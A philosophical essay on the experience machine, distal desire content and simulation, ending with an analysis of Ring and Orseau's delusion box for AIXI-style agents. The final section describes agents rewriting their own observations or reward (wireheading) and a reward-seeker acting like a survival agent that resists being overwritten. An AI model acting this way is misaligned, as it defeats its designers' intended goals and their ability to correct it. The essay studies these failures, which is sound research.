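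The study is mainly evidence about status quo bias, and it is small. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, reports 24 students per condition, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. The three students who chose prison are the best evidence for the preference argument, if they meant it, because they gave up a life that would have felt much better. The Monaco result is hard to interpret because half the students turned down reality even though it was supposed to be more pleasant.

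Basil Smith objected in 2011 that staying may be rational, because people who leave lose everyone they know. Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, emphasising that people who left would have to start again, and 71% chose to stay. In De Brigard's earlier version, which stressed how different life outside would be, 59% chose to stay. If Smith is right, many of those who stay do so because they are attached to particular people and places, and "status quo bias" is a misleading label. However, those people and places exist only in the simulation. Someone who stays for them may want the experience of their company to continue, or may care about them as if they were real.

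### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's 2014 study also tried to keep familiarity from favoring either option. In its scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students what would be best for Boris, setting aside the effects on anyone else. By Weijers's count, 54.5% of the 77 students who answered chose the machine.

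Only 16% chose the machine in Nozick's original scenario, and Weijers used intermediate versions to find what caused the difference of about 40 percentage points. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change isolates the effect of the status quo, although people may also be less attached to the status quo when it is a stranger's. An earlier version of the study, from 2011, found a similar effect for that change: 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine when the stranger's past was divided, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it wasn't.

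Weijers asked what was best for Boris, so his result bears on the welfare argument. It counts against the claim that nearly everyone thinks a real life is better for a person than a far more enjoyable simulated one. It doesn't show that most people are hedonists. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone may think reality is good for Boris and still think a great deal of extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this view, since students were much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Weijers's result has little bearing on the preference argument, because a person can think the machine would be best for a stranger and still not want it for herself.

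In a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers reported two online surveys that asked Americans what would be best for themselves. In the first, 42% of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place in a machine, compared with 16% of students in 2012, though the wording and the sample had changed. The second asked respondents to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of 101 people accepted. Interest in virtual reality and recent depression were among the traits that predicted acceptance, but Weijers tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons.

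Weijers later concluded from the two surveys that reality matters less to people than relationships do. This may be right, but the second survey took away the real friends a person would keep by staying out of the machine and also made staying out lonelier. The loneliness alone could change the mind of someone who weighs pleasure against reality. In both surveys the machine offered only simulated friends, so people who refused it in the first survey in order to keep their real friends had a preference about the world outside their experiences.

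### Pills, philosophers and the meaning of "doing well"

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested whether people object to the machinery by replacing the machine with an experience pill. The proportion who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Distrust of tanks and electrodes could explain the rise, but so could concern for reality. Buscicchi notes that the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so a person who takes it still lives in the real world among real people. The 71% who refused the machine give some support to the preference argument, though they may not have accepted the stipulations. Hindriks and Douven also found that 89% would take a pill that improved their functioning, which suggests that people don't refuse out of a general fear of pills or change.

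Guido Löhr (2019) asked whether philosophers handle experience machine scenarios better than other people. He gave several versions to both groups and found philosophers only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the scenario's stipulations or added to them. One said, for example, that his girlfriend would be sad. The study concerns how far anyone's answers can be trusted, so it bears only indirectly on both arguments. It gives no reason to prefer philosophers' judgements to the survey results.

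Other studies have asked questions less like Nozick's. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure but doesn't simulate a world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should try to bring about. This is weak evidence for either argument, because someone who cares only about experiences might still want more varied ones, and the question was about everyone's future, not the respondent's own good.

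Kneer and Haybron (2024) challenge the welfare argument more directly in *Happiness and well-being*. They ran a series of studies on how laypeople apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that the use of all these terms depended far more on a person's psychological condition than on external conditions. This suggests that people who refuse the machine may not be thinking mainly about their own well-being. The findings don't undermine the preference argument, since people can want things they don't regard as part of doing well.

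### Explaining the refusal away

Some hedonists accept that most people would refuse the machine, but explain the refusal in ways consistent with hedonism. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that all our other desires, including those that seem to conflict with hedonism, arise from our desire for pleasure. If so, people may want to stay in touch with reality only because doing so usually makes them happier. Roger Crisp (2006) suggested that people value accomplishment for its own sake because of commitments their distant ancestors acquired without much reflection.

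These explanations weaken the welfare argument much more than the preference argument. If people would want contact with reality whether or not it was good for them, their wanting it is poor evidence that it is good for them. But how a desire arose doesn't determine what it is a desire for. Daniel may love his sister because her company has made him happy since childhood, but what he wants now is still for her to recover.

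Silverstein could defend the stronger claim that people refuse the machine in order to get pleasure. That would undermine the preference argument, but it is hard to believe that people who accept that the machine offers more pleasure would refuse it for that reason. Buscicchi observes that psychological hedonists would have to appeal to unconscious desires for which there is no proof. He finds it plausible to make the weaker claim that the immediate distress of choosing the machine influences some answers, much as people put off going to the dentist. Refusing only to avoid that distress would not show that a person cares about reality.

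People may also refuse to plug in because they doubt they would survive. Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide, and Bramble discussed the worry that the machine might replace the user's consciousness with someone else's. Someone who refuses because she expects to die may still care only about her experiences, since death would end them. The test works only if she accepts that she will survive.

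### Two lives that feel the same

Lin's comparison of two people with identical experiences avoids these problems because it doesn't ask anyone to choose. A lives in the real world, and B spends his life in a machine. In the version in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), nobody cares about B or depends on him. If A is still better off than B, something besides experience affects how well off a person is. Neither life is the reader's own, so there is little room for status quo bias, and distress about plugging in is irrelevant.

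Lin's argument draws its conclusion about welfare from a direct judgement that A is better off, not from what anyone wants, so it doesn't need the premise that connects preference with welfare. A hedonist can deny that judgement or try to explain it away. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements influence people's answers, because only a real life can contribute something to the world. A reader who admires A's life more may mistake that admiration for a judgement that A is better off.

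Rowland tested a similar comparison on 81 people by rewriting the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 73 people (90%) chose the real life. Rowland's version did not require Boris's experiences to be identical in both lives, but the result still bears directly on the welfare argument.

Buscicchi objects that the survey offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had already answered a referee who raised this point. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. Another objection is the freebie problem. When both lives are equally happy, someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure is good for people has nothing to lose by choosing reality and a 1% chance of gaining something. Her choice would show that she isn't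 certain of hedonism, but not that she rejects it. Nozick's original scenario is a stricter test, because people have to give up pleasure to stay in reality.

The preference argument requires much less. Let e(w) stand for everything a person would experience in a possible future w. If she cares only about her experiences, her utility function must have the form

u(w) = v(e(w)),

where v takes nothing but her experiences as input. Whenever two futures would feel the same, e(w) is the same for both, and so is u(w), whatever function v is. Someone who prefers a real life to an exact copy of it in the machine, even slightly, has a preference that no function of this form can represent. An artificial agent whose utility depends only on its observations has the corresponding limitation.

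The two futures in Nozick's scenario feel different because the machine's program offers better experiences than real life. But a machine that can produce any experience could also produce a perfect copy of the experiences a person would have had outside. Suppose she prefers real life to the better program because she wants her life to be real, but would choose the better program over the copy if she had to be inside. If her preferences are transitive, she also prefers real life to the copy, even though the two would feel exactly the same to her.

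## What makes a desire about the world and not about the signal

When a thirsty woman gets a glass of water, she also sees it, tastes it and stops feeling thirsty. Most people would say she wanted the water, but her desire led to the taste just as reliably. The standard view of satisfaction assumes that desires have a definite content, and so does the argument that people who refuse Nozick's experience machine want a real life, so something else must explain why she wanted the water and not the taste.

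Philosophers call the water distal and the taste, or the image on her retina, proximal, because they lie at the far and near ends of the causal chain that leads to her brain. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this question of distance, the only one that matters here, from the question of what the object is represented as. People may agree that certain cells in a toad's brain represent a worm, and not an image on its retina, but disagree about whether the cells represent it as a worm, a snack or a small moving object.

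On the simplest theory, a thought is about whatever regularly causes it. But both cows and cow-shaped images on the retina regularly cause thoughts of cows, so the theory doesn't settle which of them the thoughts are about. The matching theory of desire, that people want whatever their desires regularly bring about, has the same problem, because a desire for water regularly leads to both drinking water and tasting it. Papineau adds that desires have unintended consequences, which this theory would count as part of what the person wanted.

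### Functions and learning histories

Fred Dretske proposed that an inner state represents what it has the function of indicating. Its function is what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing. Since a state can fail to perform its function, the theory allows for mistakes.

But Dretske saw that an appeal to functions doesn't settle how far along the causal chain the represented thing lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them draw them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. If the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate sediment without oxygen, the bar magnet causes them to indicate it wrongly. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic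 field, there is no error. Both descriptions fit the bacteria's history, because they reached the sediment by following the field.

Dretske's solution requires that an animal have several ways of detecting the same thing and be able to learn new ones. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which produces the same inner state. The state isn't about the image, because the sound produces it too. Nor is it about "this image or that sound", because the rat can also learn to recognise the snake's smell, and the list of signals can keep growing. On this account, the state is about the snake, which is what all the signals have in common. So if a recording of a rattle frightens the rat, the rat is wrong about there being a snake.

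Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list of signals is complete. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions the possible reply that signals the animal could have learned also count. Garson answers instead that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signals learning adds, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular list. A harder problem for Dretske is that some perception seems innate, and an animal that has learned nothing can apparently still see things at a distance.

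Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require learning, because it explains what a signal means by how an organism uses it. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog darts out its tongue. This helped the frog's ancestors because it got them food, not because of the light or the retinal image, so the signal means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, a suitable response to a leopard but not to a noise.

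Karen Neander used a different argument to conclude that the frog's signal is about something in the world. Frogs evolved to respond to light from their prey as a means of responding to the prey, and not the other way round. On her theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so the frog represents the pellet correctly. She and Millikan disagree about which property the frog represents, but they agree that the signal isn't about the light.

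Papineau applies this approach to desire, taking a desire's object to be the effect for which selection favoured the ability to form that desire. Thirst presumably evolved because it made animals drink water, and those that got only the sensation of drinking would have died. So a drug that gave the thirsty woman that sensation wouldn't satisfy her desire. Papineau rejects Russell's idea that a desire is for whatever ends it, because eating salted peanuts makes people want more, and people often stop wanting grapes they can't reach.

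On this account, it is hard to say which effect in a long chain is the one desired. Thirst leads to hand movements, swallowing, hydration and survival, and all of these helped thirst evolve. Papineau later replied that only a desire's most specific and immediate function counts, which would exclude survival, but critics doubt that this settles every case.

Learning makes the choice harder, because what rewards an animal may be a sensation. Suppose a child learns to want lemonade because it tastes sweet. Saccharin would have taught her the same desire, so her learning history gives little reason to think that she wants sugar. She may indeed not want sugar in particular, since many people who want a sweet drink are content with saccharin. If so, the theory doesn't make every desire distal.

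Daniel's desire for his sister to recover raises another difficulty. Natural selection can't have favoured a desire about her in particular, and he may never have wanted anything like it before. Critics give the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau could answer that new desires combine concepts that already have content. Daniel acquired his concept of his sister through years of dealing with her, and he can combine it with a concept of recovery that he learned elsewhere. Papineau hasn't worked this answer out in detail.

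### One object through changing appearances

Tyler Burge's account starts from perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a stable feature of a thing while the input from it changes. A tennis ball flying towards someone looks about the same size throughout, though its image on the retina grows. White paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information by the senses. As Schwarz summarises his view, perception requires that the organism have a suitable causal relation to the object and that its perceptual state involve constancies of this kind. The organism does not need language or a definition of the object.

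Peter Schulte uses constancy to explain why a perception is about an object in the world and not the image on the retina. If many different retinal images produce the same perception of a ball, no single image is a good candidate for its content. A hologram of a ball can therefore deceive someone, because her perception represents a ball in the room when there isn't one. As with Dretske's rat, someone could say that the perception is about a long list of images. Schulte excludes such lists by requiring the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes. Garson finds this requirement ad hoc and thinks constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent theories based on information alone still place content at the wrong distance.

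Even if Burge is right about perception, his account doesn't show what anyone wants. Constancy may explain how the thirsty woman can see and think about water, but someone who can think about water can also want merely to taste it. A food critic might spit out an excellent wine and still have everything he wanted from it. So distal perception makes it possible to want things in the world, but we need other evidence to tell whether a particular desire is about the world.

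### Making sense of behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that we attribute beliefs and desires to make sense of what someone does. Suppose a man in a desert walks five miles towards what looks like a lake, finds only sand, and walks on towards a well. If he had wanted only to see what looked like water, he could have stayed where he was. His behaviour makes more sense if he wanted water and the mirage deceived him.

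But two interpretations often work equally well. A woman who wants water and a woman who wants its taste, and thinks only water has it, will both go to the tap. Papineau says that actions based on true beliefs should satisfy the desires behind them, but this principle can't determine both the beliefs and the desires. He compares it to a single equation with two unknowns.

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which behaviour and evolutionary history seem to conflict. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the inner state is about the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it is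 about red, because these kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by appealing to interpretation. She argues that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see red is a sufficient reason, and it also explains why the kimu would go to the flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some kimu may never have seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one. It is hard to believe they want to avoid something they can't recognise in any way, so Pietroski seems to have the stronger argument.

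### Offering the signal without the source

Pietroski's flag suggests a general test, which is to offer an agent an easy way to get the signal without its source and see whether it accepts. The agent should accept if it wants only the signal and refuse if it wants the source.

The result depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a thirsty animal gains 1 unit of utility from a drink. It loses 0.3 by walking to a well, which certainly has water, and only 0.1 by going to a nearby dispenser, which provides the taste and feel of water but no water. Let q be the probability the animal assigns to the dispenser having water.

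| What the animal wants | Value of the well | Value of the dispenser | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensation | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Dispenser |
| Water | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | q − 0.1 | Dispenser if q is above 0.8, well if it is below |

An animal that wants water will therefore choose the dispenser if it is more than 80% sure that there is water inside. We can't infer from this choice whether it wants the signal or the source unless we know that it understands the difference. The kimu at the flag may not understand it. Someone who thinks the kimu want safety can say that they go to the flag because they have never had a chance to learn that red doesn't always mean safety.

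A tester can tell a person that the dispenser is fake, but an animal has to find out for itself, and its evidence may be another signal. If the dispenser leaves it thirsty an hour later, it may go back to the well just to stop feeling thirsty. A conclusive test would need a fake that the agent knew about when choosing but that never felt different from the real thing afterwards. Nozick's machine comes close, since its users forget they are inside.

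The tester also has to fake the right signal. Turning down his friend's guaranteed good news would show only that Daniel wants more than a message. To show that he wants more than the belief, he would also have to refuse the drug.

A collector may care whether a bottle holds the vintage on its label but still buy a perfect imitation at a hundredth of the price. Her choice shows only that authenticity isn't worth the difference to her. If she would pay even slightly more for the real vintage, and has no other reason to, then she cares about more than the taste.

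Finally, the test concerns present preferences, so it can conflict with a theory based on history. If passing molecules had happened to form an exact copy of the thirsty woman a minute ago, the copy would refuse the dispenser just as she would. But on Papineau's theory the copy would want nothing, because selection did not shape its brain. Papineau admits that most philosophers find this absurd. He replies that his theory is a scientific reduction, and that such reductions may correct everyday judgements, as the chemical account of liquids does when it counts glass as a liquid. Still, most people will find it easier to believe that the copy is thirsty than that his theory is right.

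### Deceived for a lifetime

Content externalism is the view that what a thought or desire is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Its best-known example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where a different substance, XYZ, looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes. When people on Earth think of water, they think of H₂O, while their duplicates on Twin Earth think of XYZ. Papineau extends the point to desire. Thirst on Earth evolved because it led to H₂O, so a person from Earth wants H₂O even if she knows no chemistry. If someone secretly took her to Twin Earth and gave her XYZ to drink, she would be content without having what she wanted.

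The woman can know that she wants water without doing chemistry. She only has to use her concept of water, whose object her surroundings have already fixed. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends a similar claim about language. He argues that we can know what our own words mean even if, as a causal theory of reference holds, their meanings depend on causes outside us.

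Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, starts with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him, however good the likeness. Putnam then considers brains that have always floated in a vat while computers stimulate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* sets out his unusual stipulations. The brains, the vat and the laboratory with its computers are the only objects in this world. They came about by chance, so nobody is deceiving the brains. His argument has three steps:

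1. A word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it.
2. A brain that has always been in the vat has no such connection with real brains and vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about real brains and vats, and its thought is false.

Putnam also suggested that the brain's words might refer to processes in the computer, which would make many of its ordinary beliefs true. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees with this conclusion but thinks the causal theory is too vague to establish it. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" in response to real fires, but it referred to nothing. Someone could argue that "tree", as the brain in the vat uses it, also refers to nothing.

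Chalmers instead considers what we should say if we discovered that we had always lived in a simulation. We would have learned that physical things are made of computation at a deeper level, that our minds are outside physical space but interact with it, and that someone made our universe. None of this means that there are no trees. People kept believing in trees after quantum mechanics gave them a surprising account of what trees are made of. So a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation who thinks "there is a tree" is right, because her word "tree" refers to a digital tree.

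Chalmers's argument is about beliefs, but it extends to desires on the standard view of satisfaction. On that view, a desire is satisfied in exactly the circumstances in which a belief with the same content is true. If a lifelong inhabitant uses the same concept of water in her beliefs and her desires, then whenever she correctly believes that she has water, her desire to have water is satisfied.

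Someone who entered a simulation recently is in a different position. Chalmers imagines that yesterday someone secretly connected him to a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas. His belief that he is in a Las Vegas casino is false, because he formed his concept of Las Vegas in the outside world. By the same reasoning, if he wanted to go to Las Vegas, he hasn't got what he wanted. Most people entering Nozick's machine would be newcomers like him.

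Chalmers thinks words such as "friend" and "action" don't change their reference in this way. A digital city can be what a lifelong inhabitant means by "Las Vegas", but a friend presumably has to be conscious in either world. The table applies this to two women who have the same experiences.

| What she wants | She has always lived in the simulation | She moved in yesterday without knowing |
|---|---|---|
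| A glass of water | Digital water satisfies it | Digital water doesn't satisfy it |
| To visit Las Vegas | The digital city satisfies it | The digital city doesn't satisfy it |
| To make a friend | Satisfied if the friend is conscious | Satisfied if the friend is conscious |
| That her sister recover | Depends on her sister's digital body | Depends on her sister's body outside |

The lifelong inhabitant's desires are still not about her own experiences. Digital water exists in the computer whether or not she perceives it, and another inhabitant could fool her with a digital fake. Whether her desires are satisfied also depends on how much the computer simulates. Chalmers describes a more limited simulation that covers only the inhabitant's surroundings and adds other places when she travels. Suppose Daniel had always lived in one of these. When the ward texted him, there might be no digital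 hospital and no digital patient, only a program that composes plausible messages. He would be right about the phone in his hand, but his sister's recovery wouldn't have taken place.

### Objections to the digital water

Chalmers agrees with critics that, from outside, we shouldn't call simulated water "water", just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. His claim is about what an inhabitant's word "water" refers to. He argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics, regardless of who built it or why. To do so, the computation must also cause the inhabitant's experiences in the right way, which a simulation with nobody connected to it does not.

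Other critics think that a computer can't provide everything needed to make ordinary beliefs true. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that most of the inhabitants' beliefs would be true, but not their beliefs about causes, such as that germs cause disease. Chalmers replies that digital germs do cause digital disease, through real causation in the computer. Someone might also object that nothing in the computer is arranged in space the way a lake is. Chalmers answers that "space" refers to whatever relations produce our spatial experiences, and that physicists already take seriously the idea that space emerges from something non-spatial. His answer works only if we have no more direct grasp of what space is, which a critic can reasonably deny.

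Theories based on evolutionary history raise a different problem. Suppose the lifelong inhabitant is a human brain whose ancestors all lived outside. Thirst evolved in them because it led them to H₂O. Papineau's theory then seems to imply that she wants H₂O, which she has never had, although she could learn to want digital things of other kinds. Putnam's brains, which came about by chance, would have no evolutionary history and might want nothing. Chalmers's conclusion about desire therefore depends on the assumption that a person's experience during her own lifetime determines what she wants. That assumption is plausible for the inhabitant's desires about Las Vegas and her sister, but less clearly so for her thirst.

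It is also unclear what happens to someone who stays in the simulation for forty years. Chalmers attributes the newcomer's mistake to his concepts being anchored to the world where the newcomer has spent most of his life. This suggests that a long-term resident's concept of water might come to refer to digital water. If it did, his desire for water would become satisfied without any change he could notice. His desire to see his old home again would presumably still be about the house outside the simulation.

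Finally, some desires concern the facts that a simulation changes. Gaultier (2023) quotes Chalmers's list of beliefs that would be false in a simulation, including that flowers are not digital and that our universe is the ultimate reality. Chalmers regards these as mostly scientific or philosophical beliefs. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, he maintains that life in a perfect simulation can be roughly as good as life outside. But a lifelong inhabitant might also want the contact with a deeper reality that Nozick had in mind, and the simulation cannot satisfy that desire, though it can satisfy her desires for water, trees and perhaps friends.

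## Utility defined over observations and the delusion box

Philosophers have to interpret a person's behaviour, history or surroundings to work out what her desires are about, but for an agent defined by equations they can check what its utility function takes as input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) define four agents whose utility depends only on their histories, and ask what each would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They conclude that three of the four would do it constantly and would stop doing what their designers intended.

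### How AIXI chooses

The four agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI starts in an unknown world, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and rules out those that contradict its history. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. Suppose only two programs are left, 10 and 12 bits long. The shorter one has four times the weight of the other, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. An action that would earn a reward of 0.8 in the first world and nothing in the second has an expected reward of 0.64, so AIXI chooses it over an action that would earn 0.5 in both.

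AIXI also plans ahead. In Ring and Orseau's general version, the value of taking action a after history h is

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao),

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o next. The value of a history is

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha).

The first term is the utility at that step, multiplied by a weight w for how much the agent cares about that time. The second is the value of the best action it could take next. The agent works through all possible futures in this way and picks the action with the highest value.

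ρ represents all of the agent's beliefs about the world, while u depends only on the history of its actions and observations. The agent could therefore have an excellent model of a hospital and still get no utility from a patient's recovery unless the recovery changed its observations or actions.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Another agent may still get more reward in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it exactly. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. If such an agent does something its designers didn't want, the cause is its utility function or prior beliefs, not poor planning.

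### A box the agent can program

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment sends out an observation oₑ, and the box turns it into the observation the agent receives:

o = d(a, oₑ)

Each action has one part that acts on the inner environment in the usual way and another part, a program d, that the box runs. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. For Daniel, the ward would be the inner environment and the box might be a filter on his phone that rewrites incoming texts. His friend on the ward could only send him good news, but the filter could show him anything he liked.

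Hibbard calls the box a formal version of wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading from other ways of exploiting a badly chosen reward. If a reward measures the wrong thing, designers can try to specify a better one, but that won't help if the agent can interfere with the measurement. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* models this interference with a narrower function that changes only the reward. For example, a chess judge might award −1 for a loss while the agent receives 1.

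The four agents differ in what gives them utility, and so in how they would use the box.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence it can predict |
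| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward-seeker can't do better than a box that always gives it 1. It isn't certain that the box exists, however. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r its average reward if there is a box and it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward per step is at least p · 1, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, its expected reward is at most p · r + (1 − p) · 1, since it can't earn more than 1 when there is no box. It will therefore use the box once

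p > p · r + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. An agent that already earns 0.9 has less to gain, and its threshold is about 0.91.

The agent may well start sooner, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about not trying it. Suppose instead that sending a program doesn't reduce the agent's reward and that, if there is no box, the agent earns r either way. The expected reward is then p + (1 − p) · r for trying and r for not trying, so trying is better for any p above zero when r is less than 1. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the expected rewards are 0.55 and 0.5.

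The reward-seeker can use the delusion box without being deluded. It can change only the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it can keep learning about the world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user whose reasoning and senses stay intact.

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the utility it gets. Suppose its goal is to see an apricot on a plate. Arranging this would take six steps, but the box could show it in one. Using the box is worth at least p/2 and fetching an apricot is worth at most 1/2⁶, so the goal-seeker will use the box once p exceeds 1/32. In general, the threshold is 2^(f − r), where f is the number of faked observations and r is the number of real actions. If f and r are equal, the threshold is 1, and the argument doesn't show that the goal-seeker will use the box.

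The prediction-seeker uses the delusion box instead of learning the world because learning the world would take too many mistakes. Under its method, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight of the possible environments, so it could make about a thousand errors before learning an environment with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Learning that there is a box takes fewer errors, since many environments contain one. Once the agent considers a box more likely than not, it can program the box to show endless zeros and predict them perfectly.

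### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments that fit its history. It does best when its observations rule out as many environments as possible. If it programs the box to show zeros and then sees zeros, it learns that there is a box but nothing about the inner environment.

In an example with eight equally likely environments, four contain a delusion box. An agent that only looks at the box's output can rule out the four environments without a box but can't tell the other four apart, so its utility never rises above −1/2. An agent that observes the inner environment may be able to rule out all but the true environment, which would raise its utility to −1/8. It might still use the box briefly to check that it is there.

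This utility function still doesn't express a preference about the external world, because it is computed only from the history, using the agent's prior probabilities. The knowledge-seeker studies the inner environment because that is where it can find observations that narrow down the possibilities. It would watch a patient's pneumonia to learn from it, but would have no reason to prefer that she recover.

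It can also lose interest in the world if something else is more surprising. Ring and Orseau's possible environments are deterministic programs, so an unexpected observation always rules some of them out. Random noise is just as unexpected, but the agent learns nothing from it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that this is why noise distracts an agent that seeks entropy, a measure of unpredictability. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the effect in a simulated grid with a source of random observations next to the starting square. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop exploring and watch the noise constantly. A third, which values only changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in, ignores the noise and explores normally. If a delusion box could generate random observations, agents that seek improbable observations might find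 it as attractive as the reward-seeker does.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with full proofs. The reward-seeker's threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. The claim about the knowledge-seeker is less secure, because they argue for it only for an agent that already knows how the true environment works. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Their arguments support the narrower claim that it wouldn't fool itself with the box, but don't show that it would be useful or safe.

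### Survival

Nothing can destroy the agents in this first set-up, so they lose nothing by ignoring the world. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 as long as its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They conclude that a reward-seeker with a delusion box would behave exactly like the survival agent.

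They argue for this in a special case, where the environment can replace the reward-seeker only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The reward-seeker gives itself a reward of 1 as long as it keeps its program, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward-seeker therefore gets full reward exactly when it has survived. This means the two agents have the same utility function, and since they also plan equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

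The result depends on what the replacement does. Suppose the environment could install a different simpleton that kept the reward at 1 forever. The reward-seeker would lose nothing by allowing this, but the survival agent would still resist. So the reward-seeker values survival only as a way to keep the reward high. Ring and Orseau think the special case has broader implications, which is plausible where most changes to the agent's program would interrupt its control of the box.

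Using the box makes survival harder for the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, because it replaces their observations of the world with fake ones and they can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to survive to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't give it new information, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

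A reward maximiser can have reason to protect itself even without a delusion box. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards have a weight of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. The example depends on the rewards being positive. The paper also cites earlier work on the "suicidal behavior" of agents whose rewards are negative, since an early end stops their losses.

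AIXI doesn't model its own program as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. They examine a direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world where each observation repeats its last action. After a standard adjustment to its probabilities, the agent does learn deterministic worlds. They leave open whether it would still fail if it chose its own actions.

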